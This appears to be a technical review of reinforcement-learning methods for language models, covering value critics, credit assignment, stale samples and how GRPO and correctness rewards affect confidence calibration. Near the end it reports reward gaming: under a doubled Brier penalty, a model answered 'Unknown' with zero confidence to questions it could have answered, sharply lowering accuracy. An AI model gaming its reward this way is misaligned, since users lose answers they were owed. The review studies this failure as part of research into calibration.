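Rewards in this maze are never above zero, so true values can't be either. In 14 of 15 one-step runs, the average estimate rose above zero and ended up hundreds of points too high, even though the method used a target network. Implausible values therefore also occur outside early Atari programs. With the penalties, the estimates stayed in the possible range.

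These results support the diagnosis by Park and colleagues, but they do not show that longer returns solve the problem in general. In Park and colleagues' version of the maze, with a billion recorded steps, 50-step returns reached 82% success after a million updates, compared with 5% for one-step returns. The best length seems to depend on the data and the set-up. Theory gives limited guidance. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), how much bootstrapping helps is still one of the major open problems in the field.

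In a random environment, the penalties can push values too high because a single recorded stretch may have gone well by luck. In tests with random noise added to the actions, the method still did at least as well as one-step learning.

### Which findings could apply to language models

None of these experiments involved a language model or measured anything like confidence. An inflated value estimate also differs from a confident answer because users never see the critic's predictions.

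The harm from selective replay and the bias in long returns come from off-policy data, and the overestimation that double Q-learning corrects comes from taking a maximum. PPO uses nearly on-policy data and takes no maximum, so we can learn little about it from these findings. *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the combination lock, notes that language model training mostly uses on-policy methods such as PPO and GRPO, and similarly argues that these suffer much less from accumulated errors.

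However, bootstrapping can still cause errors in PPO. With λ = 0.95, the critic is trained on targets that rely on its own estimates about 20 tokens ahead, on average. A 10,000-token response therefore involves a chain of about 500 estimates, nearly as many as in one-step learning on the 512-state lock, while a 200-token answer involves about ten. The comparison with Q-learning is loose, but it suggests that these errors are more likely to matter in long chains of reasoning than in short factual answers. Training the critic with λ = 1 should remove them.

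The findings of Ilyas and colleagues are the most relevant because they concern PPO itself, with the λ commonly used in preference training. Any part of the critic's error that comes from poor generalisation could remain even at λ = 1. But the critics in that study were small networks trained from scratch, whereas a language model's critic usually starts as a copy of a large trained network, so the 50% error may not apply to language models. RLOO and GRPO have no critic, but they estimate gradients from a limited number of samples, so noisy gradients could also be a problem for them.

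## Do language-model critics give credit to the right steps?

A critic for text generation avoids several of the classical failures. Transitions are deterministic, rewards are normally not discounted, and PPO uses nearly on-policy data and takes no maximum over the critic's estimates. Training the critic with λ = 1 also removes bootstrapping, so its errors can't grow without bound or accumulate over a long chain of targets.

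The critic must still generalise to partial responses it has never seen, and the correct prediction changes whenever the policy does. It must also tell good steps from bad ones when every position in a response has the same target. If the final answer is wrong, the target is 0 for both the sound opening and the later mistake. Suppose a step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, but the critic still predicts 0.60. Outcomes vary so much that even the correct prediction of 0.55 would have an average squared error of about 0.248 after that step, and missing the drop raises the error only to 0.250. Training on final rewards therefore does little to correct the critic's prediction.

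### A bad start and a slow signal

Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. When they used plain PPO with its usual settings, the critic's bias towards early tokens made responses much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy also fell.

Besides using λ = 1 for the critic's targets, they trained the critic before the main run on responses from the fixed starting policy, until its predictions fitted the outcomes well. They report that this raised accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the first figure comes from runs limited to 8,000 tokens and the second from runs limited to 16,000. With the 8,000-token limit throughout, plain PPO scored 5.6%, PPO with a pretrained critic 29.4%, and the full method 41.9%. GRPO, which has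 no critic, scored 35.8%.

The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two fixes. The run with only a pretrained critic has the same scores on AIME and a science test as a run that used λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy. If the two runs had the same settings, the last 12.5 points came from making the policy's updates less noisy, not from removing bootstrapping from the critic.

The policy did best with its own λ at 0.99 (41.9%) and much worse at 1 (29.4%). At 0.99, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.004% for a token 1,000 places before the end. Most of the credit in a long response must therefore have come from the critic's predictions, which suggests they contained useful information.

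Bad value estimates can ruin training even when the reward is correct. In this case, the damage was easy to see because the model wrote short responses and got most answers wrong. A critic that gave credit to the wrong steps while training proceeded normally would be harder to notice.

### Fresh continuations in place of a critic

A language model can resume from any point in a response, which most simulated environments don't allow. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) used this to replace the critic. At the start of each reasoning step, it sampled nine continuations from the current policy and took the share that reached the right answer as the value. A step's advantage is the change in that share from the start of the step to its end, and every token in the step gets the same advantage.

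They kept the rest of PPO unchanged, including settings they had tuned for the ordinary critic, so the experiment is close to an ideal test of whether credit assignment matters. They ran it on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, with models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The new method was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both sets of problems. Sampling the continuations made each update take up to five times as long for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But the small model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth as many updates and a third of the time, and the large model did so in about a third as many updates and two thirds of the time. The method also had higher test accuracy at any given training accuracy, so the gain didn't come from memorising the training problems faster.

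Kazemnejad and colleagues then measured the accuracy of PPO's critic, using the average reward from 256 continuations as a reference. They gave the critic five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether it scored the best one highest. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did barely better. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response. The researchers suspect that it had memorised typical openings and couldn't generalise to the more varied text that follows.

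Explained variance, the usual measure of how well a critic is trained, is the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for. This critic's was between 0.7 and 0.9, which looks good, but a critic can reach such a figure just by recognising which problems are easy. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, a critic that predicts 1 for the first half and 0 for the second explains all the variation in rewards without judging any of the steps.

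Near-ties between steps can explain some of the poor rankings. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so the best of five steps may be only slightly better than the others. Even with 256 continuations, the reference has a standard error of up to three percentage points, which is too large to rank near-ties reliably. But averages of nine continuations identified the best step far more often than the critic did, so near-ties can't be the whole explanation.

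### Blame for a false claim

More recently, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *TPPO* whether a critic's prediction falls when a response goes wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with PPO, using λ = 1. At five stages of training, they took 512 responses, marked nine points in each, and sampled 128 continuations from every point. They then checked whether the critic's prediction and the share of successful continuations moved in the same direction from one point to the next.

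In one response, the model correctly wrote that sin² x = 0 when a parameter is zero, then claimed that the only solution was x = 0. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

With λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before it. Suppose the critic predicted 0.5 before the false claim and 0.536 after it, and the response earned a reward of 0. The claim then gets an advantage of −0.5, and the text after it gets −0.536. An accurate critic would have given the claim nearly −1 and the later text about 0. Training still makes the false claim less likely, but it penalises the harmless text after it slightly more. With a lower λ for the policy, the critic's wrong prediction would have more effect on the claim's advantage, which would be positive at λ = 0.

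Across all the responses, the critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last. Noise in the reference could pull the result towards 50% but wouldn't normally push it below, so the last figure suggests that the critic had developed a consistent error and was not simply uninformative.

Wang and colleagues propose a critic that predicts changes in value. If the reward is 0 or 1, the value V is the probability of success, and Bayes' rule gives

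log-odds(V after a token) − log-odds(V before it) = log [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)],

where log-odds(V) = log(V / (1 − V)). The probabilities on the right come from the policy's continuations that end in success and those that end in failure. If success and failure are equally likely and a token is three times as common in successful continuations, the chance of success rises from 50% to 75%. The new critic outputs one such change for each token, adds the changes up, and converts the total into a probability. It learns from the same final rewards as before.

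The researchers trained different critics on the same fixed policy. The new critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, which is still poor, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. Yet in full training, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.5% with PPO to 45.9%, and a smaller model gained 7.0 points.

A two-point improvement in direction seems too small to explain an eight-point gain in accuracy. The measure counts every change equally, so a critic could get the few large changes right and still score close to 50%. The new critic may also have helped in other ways, since the policy had smaller gradients and produced more varied outputs.

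Wang and colleagues also found that the sign of the advantage matched the reference 15 to 20 points more often with the new critic. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because with λ = 1 and a reward of 0 or 1, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage after success and a negative one after failure. A critic can therefore do well on this measure without distinguishing between steps.

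### Larger critics and critics that reason

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained language-model critics of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed policy. They trained each size ten times with different random seeds. The average error was much the same at every size, but the error varied sharply from seed to seed.

Shan and colleagues think that an ordinary critic does too little computation, because it has to output a number after one pass through the network. Judging whether a half-finished proof will succeed can require working through the rest of it. They cite a proof that in some decision problems, computing the value is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Researchers widely believe that a Transformer of fixed depth can't solve every polynomial-time problem in a single pass, though it can if it writes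 out intermediate steps. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a critic can't compute the values of ordinary mathematics solutions in one pass.

The alternative critic reasons in text and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because that chance depends on which model has to finish the solution. After the same step, a strong model may be almost certain to succeed while a weaker one gets stuck. GPT-5, which had no training on this policy, had a mean squared error of 0.129 with that prompt. An eight-billion-parameter critic trained for the task had an error of 0.051.

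The reasoning critic chose the best of eight possible next steps 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. With two steps to choose from, the figures were 71.1%, 60.4% and 50%. So the ordinary critic had some ability to rank steps, perhaps because the researchers had pretrained it carefully on a fixed policy.

Better rankings modestly improved the final policy. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 51.9% with the reasoning critic, 50.4% with the method from Yuan and colleagues, 50.2% with GRPO and 49.9% with RLOO. The reasoning critic was no better than GRPO or RLOO on two of the six tests, and it needed about 2.1 times as much computation per update as standard PPO.

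### Critics for long agent tasks

An agent may take dozens of actions before a task succeeds or fails, which makes credit harder to assign. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested PPO's critic on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They returned to the same point in a task, sampled several actions and, after each one, ran the task to the end several times. For the decisions furthest from the end, the critic's ranking of pairs of actions was close to chance. The critic's loss also fell at first during training and then rose.

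Liu and colleagues gave the critic a second output, which estimates the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. An action earns extra credit if it raises this probability, and the extra credit counts for more when the estimates have been reliable. With this method, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had a 97.4% success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 80.4% with PPO.

The success predictions can't explain all of the improvement. On BFCL-v4, a test of tool use, PPO scored 36.25% and the full method 51.75%. When the researchers removed the predictions, the method still scored 43.25%, so nearly half of the gain must have come from something else in the set-up.

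Critics are also being used again to train large commercial agents. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Z.AI used for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. The method makes only one attempt per task, so a critic provides the point of comparison that GRPO gets by averaging over a group of attempts.

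To make the critic work, Hou and colleagues pretrained it on a large amount of data, updated it twice for every policy update, and froze its attention layers, where training had been unstable. They also made the advantage calculation skip text from the environment, since the model hadn't written it. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the method raised a smaller model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved version of GRPO. *Li²SAO* (2026), which builds on this method, treats errors from a critic without such pretraining as the central problem.

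### The case for doing without a critic

Many developers have stopped using critics because they use a lot of computing resources and are hard to train. In the experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, the critic for a seven-billion-parameter model took up another 112 gigabytes of memory. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) first used PPO to train a model to write useful comments on programs, but switched to GRPO because PPO's value predictions were too unstable.

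GRPO often does as well as PPO or better, even though it assigns credit uniformly. If credit assignment were as important as the theory suggests, GRPO should do much worse. The table shows accuracy or success rates from five of the studies that compare the two methods.

| Study and test | GRPO, no critic | Standard critic | Improved critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, AIME, 8,000 tokens | 35.8% | 5.6% | 41.9% |
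| Shan and colleagues, six mathematics tests | 50.2% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, seven mathematics tests | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 80.4% | 97.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, ScienceWorld | 49.1% | 24.0% | 66.5% |
| Hou and colleagues, SWE-Bench Verified | 27.0% | not reported | 29.8% |

The standard critic in Shan and colleagues' study already included both fixes from Yuan and colleagues. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science experiments. The GRPO figure for SWE-Bench Verified includes a correction for outdated data.

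Uniform credit is crude, but it is right on average, and if most steps hardly affect the outcome, there is little credit to distribute. Dropping a critic that ranks steps no better than chance also loses little.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, dropped both the critic and the group. Their method makes one attempt at each task and subtracts the average reward over a batch of different tasks from each attempt's reward. Every token in a failed attempt gets the same penalty, which the researchers acknowledge also penalises useful steps. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method still scored 98.3% on familiar ALFWorld settings and 96.5% on new ones. Liu and colleagues reached 97.4% from the same model with their improved critic. The training set-ups differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the *FlashREINFORCE* result shows that an agent can learn long tasks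 very well without any credit assignment within an attempt.

Even without a critic, the way the loss is averaged can distort learning. Suppose a successful response has 100 tokens and a failed one has 300, with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. If the loss averages over all 400 tokens, the negative credit outweighs the positive by three to one. When Hu and colleagues averaged this way, responses grew until 45.3% of them hit the length limit. Keeping the same reward but averaging within each response first, so that every response counted equally, prevented this.

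The improved critics beat GRPO in every row of the table, so better credit seems to help. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up. The method from Yuan and colleagues was six points ahead of GRPO in their own experiment, but only 0.2 points ahead when Shan and colleagues tested it. Researchers also tend to spend more effort tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with.

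Finer credit doesn't require a critic. A method called GiGPO has none and instead compares actions that an agent took from the same state in different attempts. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it scored 90.8% on ALFWorld, 13 points more than GRPO. Together, the results suggest that credit assignment affects how fast and how far a model improves, but they don't support the idea that uniform credit generally makes training fail.

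### Stale and mismatched samples

PPO's theory assumes fresh data, which developers who train agents often don't have. Some attempts take far longer than others, and waiting for the slowest leaves expensive chips idle. Developers therefore update the policy while other attempts are still running, so the policy may change several times before an attempt ends. A mismatch can occur even without this delay, because developers usually generate text with one program and compute updates with another. Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studies how the two programs assign different probabilities to the same tokens.

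The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies a token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. If the probability was 0.2 then and is 0.3 now, the update is multiplied by 1.5. This corrects for the choice of token but not for the text before it, which the current model might no longer write.

Hu and colleagues give a limit on the error that remains:

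error ≤ 2A · (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)².

Here A is the largest possible advantage, T is the number of tokens, and each ε is the largest gap between the old and new policies at that position, measured as the total probability moved between tokens. If A is 1 and every gap is 0.001, the limit is 0.02 for a response of 100 tokens. For 1,000 tokens it is 2, which is more than the range of a reward between 0 and 1. Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens would also correct for the earlier text, but a ratio of 1.01 per token becomes about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, so a few responses would dominate the update.

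Experiments confirm that old data can harm training. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that average accuracy fell for GRPO and two of its variants as the number of updates per batch of responses rose from 4 to 16. When Hou and colleagues trained models asynchronously, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Training became stable once they ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much. In the mathematics runs, these were tokens with a probability ratio below 0.7 or above 6.

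In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs with different random seeds followed nearly identical curves and all collapsed in the same batch, so the collapse doesn't seem to be due to chance. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the problem to negative-advantage tokens that the current policy has already become much less likely to write. The rest of the old data was still useful, so discarding all the old data would be wasteful.

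The mismatch between programs is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that a small numerical difference can send a token to different sub-networks in the two programs, which increases the difference in the final probabilities. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording the route during generation and reusing it in training. But better numerical agreement may not be the only solution. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch changes during training, and that repeatedly halving the learning rate kept it at a safe level.

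GRPO has no critic, so these collapses must come from the policy update. Learning can therefore be unstable even when answers are checked automatically and there is no critic, especially for agents that train on long and outdated attempts.

### From accuracy to confidence

Nearly all of these experiments use tasks with checkable outcomes and measure accuracy, response length or collapse. They seldom measure how confident the model was when it was wrong. The closest measure they use is entropy, which is how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *BAPO* (2025) reports that entropy fell faster under GRPO as the data became more outdated. Lower entropy means the policy gives more probability to the tokens it favours, which is one sense of confidence. But entropy also falls when a model learns the right answers, and an average over all tokens doesn't show whether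 the model became surer of its mistakes.

None of the comparisons between critics uses a preference reward, so their results might not carry over to preference training. On a mathematics problem, sampling continuations from a step measures how likely the policy is to reach the right answer. With a learned reward model, the same procedure would measure the expected proxy reward. If the reward model overrates confident wording, even a perfectly accurate critic would give that wording positive credit, so better credit assignment could make confident errors more common.

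## Does a correct reward remove confident errors?

If flawed reward models or inaccurate critics were the only causes of confident errors, training without either should prevent them. GRPO with a verifiable reward comes close to testing this, because it checks each answer instead of using a reward model and has no critic. If a model trained this way still becomes overconfident, something else must be contributing.

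### More accurate and more confident

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. On AIME 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training.

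They also measured overconfidence, using a version of calibration error that counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests, for token probabilities and for confidence the model stated as a number. Accuracy differs between the two because asking for a number changed some answers.

| Confidence measure | Stage | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence | AUC |
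|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated number | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Overconfidence rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. Calibration error fell for both, helped by the rise in accuracy.

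Some of these numbers are inconsistent. By its formula, the overconfidence measure can't exceed the calibration error, but after training it does (0.362 against 0.248). On AIME 2024, an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% would mean a calibration error of at least 0.55, but the reported figure is 0.37. Ma and colleagues must have calculated some of the figures differently from how they describe. The fall in AUC is easier to trust because it depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. After training, both kinds of confidence were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence was barely better than chance.

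The same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B didn't cleanly replicate the rise in overconfidence. Calibration error fell on four of the five tests and rose only on AIME 2024, from 0.710 to 0.731. On problems from the 2024 American Mathematics Competitions, it fell by 17.8 points while accuracy rose by only 3.7, so the model probably became less confident there. But the model was still badly calibrated after training. On AIME 2025, it got 4.4% of the problems right and had a calibration error of 0.582.

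### What a correctness reward pays for

As in the earlier example with three dates, a correctness reward favours always giving the most likely answer. Suppose a model accurately assigns one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. It would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time if it sampled its answers from those probabilities, and 60% of the time if it always gave the first answer.

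More generally, a model that gives the first answer with probability q earns an average reward of

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which rises all the way to q = 1, although the first answer is still right only 60% of the time. In the words of *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model for choosing among options, such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability".

The reward in this example is correct, and a perfect learning algorithm would reach the same result. Even with a KL penalty at β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the first answer a probability of 98.8%.

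The model could still write that it is 60% sure of the first answer. But a correctness reward does not depend on that statement, so it does not train the model to state its confidence accurately.

Ma and colleagues offer a related proof that the best policy under a correctness reward puts all its probability on one correct response. Their detailed version proves less, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. The proof also doesn't directly explain errors, because the response it describes is correct. They argue that the model's near-certainty carries over to similar new questions, where the same kind of response may be wrong.

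### Group-relative advantages and calibration

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, give a more specific account of how GRPO harms calibration. They took the average log-probability per token as a response's confidence. Because this isn't a probability of being right, they assessed it with the AUC rather than by comparing it with accuracy. The AUC here is the chance that a right response has higher confidence than a wrong response to the same question. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, accuracy rose and the AUC steadily fell.

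Wang and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, GRPO's comparison with the group average is the same as pairing right responses with wrong ones and widening the confidence gap t within each pair. An increase of a given size counts equally however wide the gap already is, whereas the AUC depends only on whether each gap is positive.

Suppose two pairs have confidence gaps of 2 and 0.1, and an update changes them to 6 and −0.5. The total gap rises from 2.1 to 5.5, but the AUC falls from 1 to 0.5 because the wrong response in the second pair now has the higher confidence.

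Wang and colleagues replaced this with the loss

log(1 + exp(−t/τ)),

which hardly changes once a gap is wide. With τ = 0.5, the update in the example would raise the total loss from 0.62 to 1.31, so training would resist it. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.79 with the new method and 0.54 with GRPO. Accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better, though they tested only mathematics.

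The proof shows only that GRPO doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline they observed to GRPO overfitting easy problems, which makes the model more confident in both correct and incorrect responses.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found this pattern in the same model. After GRPO, the average log-probability per token was higher for both right and wrong responses, and the gap between them was narrower. An entropy bonus reduced both effects, and an entropy penalty made them worse. Accuracy doesn't seem to require the loss of entropy, since a run in which entropy stayed near its starting level did better on AIME 2024 than one in which it collapsed.

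Both studies started from a base model that had not been through preference training, so a bias left over from an earlier reward model can't explain their results, though it might explain those for Qwen3-8B.

The algorithm can also cause overconfidence even when accurate probabilities maximise the expected reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict uncertain yes-or-no outcomes, with a reward equal to the log of the probability given to the actual outcome. Models trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated, while those trained with GRPO were highly overconfident. Bereket and Leskovec traced the difference to a step in GRPO that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

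Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model predicts 80% in one response and 90% in another. The 90% prediction earns 0.12 more than the other if the event happens and 0.69 less if it doesn't. On average it earns 0.04 less, so training should favour the accurate prediction. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns either gap into an advantage of +1 for the response with the higher reward and −1 for the other. The 90% prediction gets +1 four times out of five, so its average advantage is +0.6 and training favours it over the accurate one.

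Removing the division fixed the miscalibration, which is good evidence that a learning algorithm can create overconfidence under a sound reward, even without a critic. But the division can't explain every case of overconfidence, because Wang and colleagues had already removed it from their version of GRPO.

### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO compared

In the 60/40 example, the supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are 60% and 40%, so this training should preserve the odds that a correctness reward removes.

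Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared the two methods on three sizes of Qwen3. They trained on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA or OpenAI Moderation, a set of prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. They also tested the models on OpenBookQA, which has science questions, and XSTest, a second set of safe and unsafe prompts. They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token. The table gives accuracy, then calibration error in points, for the largest model. The last row shows a corrected form of GRPO.

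| Training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA (not in training) | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5%, 16.8 | 91.6%, 7.2 | 81.8%, 17.3 | 83.6%, 15.5 |
| Supervised | 81.3%, 6.0 | 91.8%, 4.3 | 88.1%, 3.9 | 86.8%, 6.8 |
| GRPO | 83.8%, 14.8 | 94.4%, 4.9 | 88.8%, 10.7 | 86.2%, 13.5 |
| Corrected GRPO | 82.4%, 10.6 | 95.6%, 1.8 | 88.5%, 7.1 | 88.7%, 6.4 |

The models were already overconfident before GRPO training, which raised their accuracy but left them overconfident. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the models before this training, at least 94% of the final answers had a probability above 0.99. GRPO therefore had almost no responses with lower confidence to reinforce.

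They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer at least 92% of the time and was still almost certain of it. The final token seems to reflect what the reasoning concluded, not how likely the conclusion is to be true. How often separate attempts reach the same answer might be a better measure of the model's uncertainty.

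The supervised models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so part of the difference in calibration may come from the reasoning rather than the training method.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data for seven tasks with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. On classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. On the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

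Average calibration error was 0.163 before this training, 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.135 after GRPO and 0.117 after DPO. The developer had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the result mainly shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration afterwards. All seven tasks were in the training data, so the result doesn't show whether the repair would carry over to new tasks.

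On TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. The same change increased the repaired model's lookups from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to choose how cautious to make it.

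### Paying for honest confidence

Training can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Suppose the model states confidence c, has a probability p of being right, and loses the squared gap between c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This penalty is the Brier score, proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts. Its average is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

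The last term doesn't depend on c, so the average penalty is smallest when c equals p. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average if it states 60%, 0.33 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The unsquared gap isn't a proper scoring rule, because the same model would do best by stating 100%.

The Brier score is a bad reward on its own because a model can get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with zero confidence. If the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, its expected loss is p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward alone in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and the model's accuracy fell almost to zero.

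Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a right answer. With honest confidence, the average reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so the model gains by being right as often as it can and by stating its chances accurately. The same reward follows from the threshold scoring proposed by Kalai and colleagues, if one averages over all thresholds t with weights of 2(1 − t).

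If the Brier penalty counts twice as much as correctness, the average reward becomes 2p² − p, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so on every question it would probably get wrong, the model does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns a reward of zero.

Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in practice. They tested Qwen2.5-3B on questions about several text passages, some of which they had removed. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0% with a correctness reward, 20.3% with the single Brier penalty and 9.6% with the double one. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the double penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The model gave this response to questions it could have answered, although it might be welcome from an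 assistant that would otherwise invent a fact.

A sound reward formula can also reduce accuracy. One of the schemes that Tan and colleagues proved safe from this kind of gaming lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by 13 to 20 points compared with a correctness reward, while the single Brier penalty lowered it by about 2 points or less.

*SanSi* applies the same idea to the probabilities themselves by subtracting the probability of the chosen answer from its reward. In the 60/40 example, the first answer earns 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on average and the second earns 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so nothing pushes the model away from the correct odds. If the first answer's probability rose to 90%, it would earn −0.3 and the second would earn +0.3, which would push the first answer's probability back down. After training, the user can still get 60% accuracy by taking the most probable answer.

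In three runs, training with this reward gave *SanSi*'s model calibration errors of 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for supervised training. Accuracy was within a point of that from supervised training. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to damage calibration.

### Accuracy costs and new tasks

Damani and colleagues report that their reward greatly improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, both on tasks like those in training and on other tasks. Ma and colleagues tested the same method on Qwen3-8B and concluded that it sacrifices accuracy. It scored 32.8% on AIME 2024, where GRPO scored 40.0%, and 26.7% on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, where GRPO scored 32.0%.

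The loss of accuracy in mathematics looks smaller across all five tests. When both models had to state their confidence, the one trained with the calibration reward averaged 56.5% and the one trained with GRPO averaged 57.4%. The calibration-reward model scored higher on three of the tests and lower on the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. But the GRPO model averaged 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence, so a developer who needs only answers would lose about four percentage points by using the calibration reward.

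Ma and colleagues attribute the worse calibration to a conflict between raising accuracy and reducing calibration error. If a model is overconfident and its confident responses are right more often, making right responses more likely also raises its average confidence. In their proof, they hold the model's accuracy fixed when working out how to reduce calibration error, although higher accuracy also reduces it. The conflict is therefore less general than they suggest.

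Their remedy is to reward the reasoning for correctness and the confidence statement for calibration, applying each reward only to its own tokens. Average accuracy was 60.8% and calibration error was 0.128. When they applied both rewards to the same tokens, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error rose to 0.258, which suggests the separation helps.

The target for stated confidence is less sound. It is the average of the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group of eight. The penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target, not the squared difference. Suppose 60% of a group's answers are right and the model can't tell which. The target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the model gets the lowest average penalty by always stating 80% confidence.

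The corrected GRPO from Yaldiz and colleagues has a similar bias. It trains the final token towards certainty when the answer is right and towards equal probabilities when the answer is wrong. With two options and a 60% chance of being right, this also leads to 80% confidence. The method still lowered calibration error on both datasets outside the training data, and the largest model was more accurate on them than with GRPO. But those datasets contained the same kinds of task as the training data.

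A squared penalty would remove the bias, but the model's true chance of answering correctly would still be unknown. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) estimates this chance from repeated responses to the same question, as Ma and colleagues do. If the true chance is 60%, an estimate from eight responses has a standard error of 17 percentage points.

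### From checked answers to open questions

These experiments show that overconfidence can grow or persist without a learned reward model or a critic, but not how much of the overconfidence in chat assistants has the same cause. A mathematics problem has one right answer, while people may judge an answer to an open question by its tone, detail and usefulness as well as its accuracy. The sharpening in the 60/40 example happens with any reward, so if raters slightly prefer assured answers, both the sharpening and that preference would contribute to overconfidence.

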